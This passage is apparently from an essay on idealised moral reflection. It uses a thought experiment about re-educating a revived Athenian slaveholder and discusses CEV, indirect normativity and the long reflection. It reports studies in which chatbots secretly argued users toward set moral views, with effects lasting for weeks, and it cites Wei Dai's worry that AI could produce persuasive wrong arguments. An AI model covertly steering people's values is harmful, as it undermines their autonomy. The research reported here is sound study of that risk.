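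The study's 124 participants first judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Participants had about 49 exchanges each on average, or two or three per dilemma. Two weeks after the discussion, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

Each group moved towards its chatbot's outlook. Just after the conversations, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rules than the other group did, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the other group leaned more towards the greatest overall good, by 0.98. After two weeks the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. A gap of 0.53 means that the average member of one group scored higher than about 70 percent of the other group.

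In a second experiment, 274 Americans either talked to one of the chatbots or worked alone, then gave their views on eleven proposed laws that neither chatbot had mentioned. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which seemed to make them less willing to vote for each of the eleven, from compulsory vaccination to legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues suggest that they had become warier of actively supporting something that might be wrong. The other chatbot had no clear effect of this kind. In the same way, a teacher who never mentioned women's rights might make the Athenian more cautious about every reform on the test list.

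The other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people, mostly in their twenties, at the University of Hong Kong. They rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at the job. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued against their first ratings, and four others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

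| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral questions | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift towards strictness had an effect size of 1.58 just after the conversation and more than 2 at the follow-up. The shift towards leniency was smaller, at 0.83 and then 1.05. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which the researchers took as a sign that participants had not noticed the persuasion attempt.

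Neither study is conclusive. The Hong Kong chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. The researchers say that further checks ruled this out, but the comparison ratings were already close to the middle, so they could not have drifted much. The main Cambridge experiment asked about the same twenty dilemmas each time, so some people may have remembered their answers. Neither study followed people for more than about two weeks after the conversations. Still, in both studies ordinary adults moved in the direction the chatbot was told to push them, and the Athenian will spend thousands of hours with his teachers.

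### Company, solitude and the right to stop

The Athenian also needs time away from his teachers, some of it with other Greeks, who can tell him when he has started saying things he would once have laughed at. But like-minded people also make one another's views more extreme. In 2005 researchers had small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. After about fifteen minutes on each topic, the liberal groups had mostly become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in private answers. Ten revived slaveholders who met every week might also become more extreme in their views. The Athenian should write down what he thinks before he talks to anyone, and see other Greeks often but not exclusively.

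People give in more easily when they are tired. Steven Frenda and colleagues had volunteers do tasks on a computer and warned them never to press the escape key. The researchers later asked them to sign a false statement that they had pressed it. At the first request, 18 percent of those who had slept signed, compared with 50 percent of those who had stayed awake all night. The Athenian's teachers should therefore never ask him for a conclusion at the end of a long day.

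The education may be hardest on the revived person when it works. A study of 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq found that those who had killed, or felt responsible for a killing, had more symptoms of trauma and more trouble with anger and alcohol, even after allowing for how much fighting they had seen. If the Athenian comes to see that he wronged the two Thracians, he will have no way to apologise to them. He will need a doctor and friends who want nothing from him, and his teachers must not treat his misery as a sign of progress.

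The Athenian must be able to stop the course, but telling him so is not enough. Milgram told his volunteers that they could keep the money just for turning up, and most of them still carried on with the experiment. It would be safer to end the course every year and restart it only if the Athenian asked for it after a month away. His doctor should also be able to suspend it.

If people can leave the course, the teachers have to count those who do, or the results could mislead. Suppose 50 of 100 slaveholders would finish the course opposed to slavery and 50 would finish in favour of it. If 30 of those in favour get annoyed and leave, 50 of the remaining 70, or 71 percent, will oppose it.

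### The final judgement

After fifty years, someone has to ask the Athenian what he thinks. He should first spend a year away from everyone who taught him. The return test requires him to go home, which he cannot do, and this year is the nearest substitute. He should then answer in writing, to a person who will not pass the answer on to his teachers. He should have recordings of his lessons and a letter he wrote in his first year about what he hoped would not happen to him.

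His judges should also ask him to argue both sides. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed testing whether people can explain an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell they disagree with it. If the Athenian can write a defence of slavery that other Greeks think is sincere, and a case against it that a historian of abolition thinks is sincere, he probably understands the two views he is choosing between.

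If the Athenian's teachers predicted his answer to spare him the work of reaching it, he would wait for their prediction instead of making up his own mind. Carlsmith lists this kind of passivity among the problems with idealised values.

### Why agreement with us is the wrong measure

Whether the revived man rejects slavery at the end is a poor test of the course if his teachers can keep revising the syllabus and trying again with a fresh copy of him until he does. Suppose his final opinion is as random as a coin toss, whatever anyone teaches him. The teachers would still have an 87.5 percent chance of at least one success within three attempts and a 97 percent chance within five. They would then publish the successful syllabus, even though it had no effect on his opinion.

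In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky worried about what he called gerrymandering, which is going through one workable solution after another to find one that suits you especially well. He would allow the designers of a powerful AI at least three tries, but thought they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen.

Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine and want to avoid a terrible mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to study the Quran would be useless, so they have to find advice that would help someone escape errors he cannot see. Yudkowsky would give the programmers advice of that kind, including not to check whether humanity ended up following Islam, and would follow it himself. By the same reasoning, the Athenian's teachers should use only rules they would accept if revived Athenians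 were teaching Londoners.

His agreement also means little if the same methods could have persuaded him of something bad. Suppose the course leads 95 percent of learners to reject slavery. If equally skilled teachers could use its methods to persuade 60 percent of learners that it is fine to enslave left-handed people, learners accept the good view only about 1.6 times as often as the bad one. If those teachers could persuade only 5 percent, the ratio is 19, and the agreement means much more. Researchers could measure this ratio with volunteers who knew that some of their lessons would be misleading. The Hong Kong chatbot might score poorly, since it moved people both ways, though further towards strictness than towards leniency.

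### A hundred educations

Suppose we could make a hundred copies of the Athenian as he was on his first morning and educate each one. Forty copies have modern teachers, forty have ancient ones, and twenty have a mixed team. In each of the first two groups, half the copies begin with facts and half with moral arguments. The mixed team tosses a coin to decide which to begin with. The table gives two invented results.

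| Teachers | First lessons | Copies | Reject slavery: result A | Reject slavery: result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | Facts | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Modern | Arguments | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Ancient | Facts | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Ancient | Arguments | 20 | 19 | 6 |
| Mixed | Coin toss | 20 | 19 | 13 |
| All | | 100 | 95 | 63 |

In result A, 95 percent reject slavery in every group, so his view depends on neither the teachers nor the order of lessons. In result B, 95 percent reject it under modern teachers and 30 percent under ancient ones, whatever the order of lessons. The combined figure of 63 percent is misleading here, because it makes him look mildly opposed to slavery when he mostly agrees with whoever taught him.

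Small differences between groups would not matter much, because they could arise by chance. If every copy had a 95 percent chance of rejecting slavery, there would still be about a one in three chance that in at least one of the five groups, 17 or fewer copies rejected it.

Result B would not show which teachers had misled him. The modern ones may have pressed him too hard, or the ancient ones may have left out what slaves had said about their lives. The test is fair only if both teams have to teach the same checked facts. After that, each copy could spend ten years with the other team. If nearly all the copies then rejected slavery, the ancient teachers had probably been keeping something from him. If each copy agreed with whichever team had taught it last, he would have no settled view on slavery.

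Result A has limits too. All hundred copies lived in a world without legal slavery, and that may have caused the opinion they share. A stricter test would house some of them in a reconstructed Athens, though it could not include real slaves.

### Whether it is right to copy him

If each copy is conscious, the test puts a hundred men through fifty years of difficult schooling each, or 5,000 years in total. If each has a 2 percent risk of a breakdown, the chance that at least one breaks down is about 87 percent.

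The Athenian might consent, and every copy would remember consenting. But he would have agreed without knowing which copy he would be, and the organisers expect some of the copies' teachers to mislead them. The organisers may also plan to switch the copies off when the experiment ends. Ending a hundred lives for that reason looks like a clear case of what Nick Bostrom has called *mind crime*, the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer. The Athenian could also fairly object that the organisers, who are teaching him why slavery is wrong, created a hundred people for their own use.

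One way to avoid this problem is to treat the copies as separate people, like a hundred brothers, each with a home, an income and a normal lifespan. Another is to use a model that is too simple to be conscious. Yudkowsky thought this might limit the accuracy of predictions about individuals, though predictions about a whole population might still be reliable. He also worried that it could bias the results or make some questions impossible to study, including which simulations are conscious. He asked readers to raise the problem with him again in a year.

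Copies might also behave differently because they know or suspect what they are. A man who realises that he is one of a hundred copies could start giving answers meant to please whoever decides how long he lives. The organisers could instead teach a hundred different Athenians, in ordinary bodies, and assign teachers at random. They would learn whether the choice of teacher affects the views Athenians in general come to hold, but not whether this man would have reached different views with another teacher.

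### Plans for everyone at once

Several writers have proposed something like this education for all of humanity. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a machine would model everyone's reflection and act on the result, so a mistake would affect people who never agreed to take part. Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers could switch the machine off but not steer it. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the machine should fail visibly and safely rather than act on a guess.

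He admitted that these safeguards do not guarantee a good result. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness on reflection, the other four-fifths might vote to shut them out. He would not block this outcome in advance, because doing so would put the programmers in charge of everyone else. A Last Judge could refuse the result, but it is hard to imagine one who would never rely on their own opinions when deciding. The Athenian, for example, might reject a future in which women were free.

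Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind exactly. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for telling a machine how to work out what is valuable without telling it the answer. In Christiano's version, the machine has a mathematical description of a particular person. It estimates what goal that person would write down after thinking for an extremely long time in an imaginary setting with enormous computing power, and then pursues that goal. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously turn out terribly, but did not consider it an adequate solution.

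This approach is appealing because, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, people who disagree about what "human values" means might still be able to teach a machine good principles of ethical method. But the result could depend heavily on which person the machine modelled and what surroundings it gave them, and the hundred educations test for this. *Indirect decision theory* points out that a process of reflection has to meet a much higher standard if it will decide the whole future than if it will only judge today's actions. For example, the Athenian might say after ten years that nobody should leave infants outdoors, and still be a bad choice to design the next million years.

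In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It should then spend as long as it needs thinking about what to do with its future, while avoiding anything irreversible. He and William MacAskill call this period the *long reflection*, and it could last for centuries. Real people, rather than simulated ones, would do the thinking in the open, so they could notice and correct mistakes.

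But somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling the galaxy or rewriting their own minds in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that this would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty, which he calls the *lock-in paradox*. People may have to lock in some institutions to keep other people from locking in values.

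Wei Dai doubts that humans are safe enough for any of these plans. He compares human values to an AI system that works well on familiar examples and badly on unfamiliar ones. An AI whose goal really was to help could still give people more power than their moral habits can handle, or find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He adds that manipulation is easier to automate than defence, because a manipulator can check whether the target now believes what was intended, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

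One reply is that people can catch bad arguments by reasoning carefully about them. Another commenter thought that reflection is the danger and gut feeling is the safeguard. If a theory implies that a whole class of people must die for the good of society, feeling sick is a sign that the theory is wrong. This safeguard would have helped Hilarion only if he had felt sick at the thought of leaving a daughter outdoors, and it would not have helped the spectator in the arena, who enjoyed what he was watching.

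### Protecting his values and letting them change

Any safeguard that protects the Athenian from manipulation can also keep him from learning. In the slaveholder calculation, a man who has learned the facts turns against slavery when his concern for slaves passes about 0.22. If he starts at 0.1 and his hosts promise never to let his concern move more than 0.1 from where it began, a cult could not change him much, but his concern would stop at 0.2 and he would never stop approving of slavery.

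The hosts could limit how fast the Athenian's views change instead of how far. If his concern could rise by at most 0.02 a year, it would take about six years to reach 0.22. That would give him time to take breaks, argue and reconsider. A patient manipulator could also wait six years, but would have to keep deceiving him the whole time while a rival team of teachers and a lawyer watched.

It also makes sense to protect him more carefully from steps he can't take back. He needs no special protection from reading a book, because he can later read others that change his mind again. But the man he was at the start should be able to veto anything permanent, such as a drug that would alter his sympathies, perhaps through the letter he wrote in his first year. Limiting the veto to permanent steps keeps his old values from blocking every change.

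The plan assumes that the Athenian's values will eventually settle. A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* questioned whether values ever do, since they may be adaptations to surroundings that keep changing, and no society has yet reached a final set. If they never settle, the answer he gives after fifty years, at ninety, could still change. His hosts should therefore be reluctant to act on it in ways they couldn't reverse if he later changed his mind.

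### People who never start

All of this depends on the Athenian agreeing to be taught. He has good reason to agree, because he is a stranger who needs to understand the place he lives in. A slaveholder who still had his friends, his seat in the assembly and his slaves would have much less reason to spend fifty years on a course that might lead him to free the slaves.

Several people raised this objection to Habryka's argument about dictators. They worried less about what Vladimir Putin would value after ideal reflection than about whether he would reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and a ruler with absolute power can dismiss any adviser, human or artificial, who says something unwelcome. CEV avoids the problem in theory, because the machine works out what people would think after reflection, without requiring them to reflect. But someone who controls such a machine would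 have to choose to run it that way, when he could tell it to do what he wants now.

Forcing a powerful person to take the course would not be faithful education, even if anyone could do it. It is more practical to keep any one person from becoming that powerful, so that those who decline to reflect still have to live with people who can vote, sue and say no.

The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius chose to reflect on his conduct, and filled notebooks with reminders to be just, to control his temper and to remember that all human beings are related. The historian Cassius Dio says that he disliked bloodshed so much that he made gladiators fight with blunted weapons when he was watching. But he did not close the arenas or free Rome's slaves.
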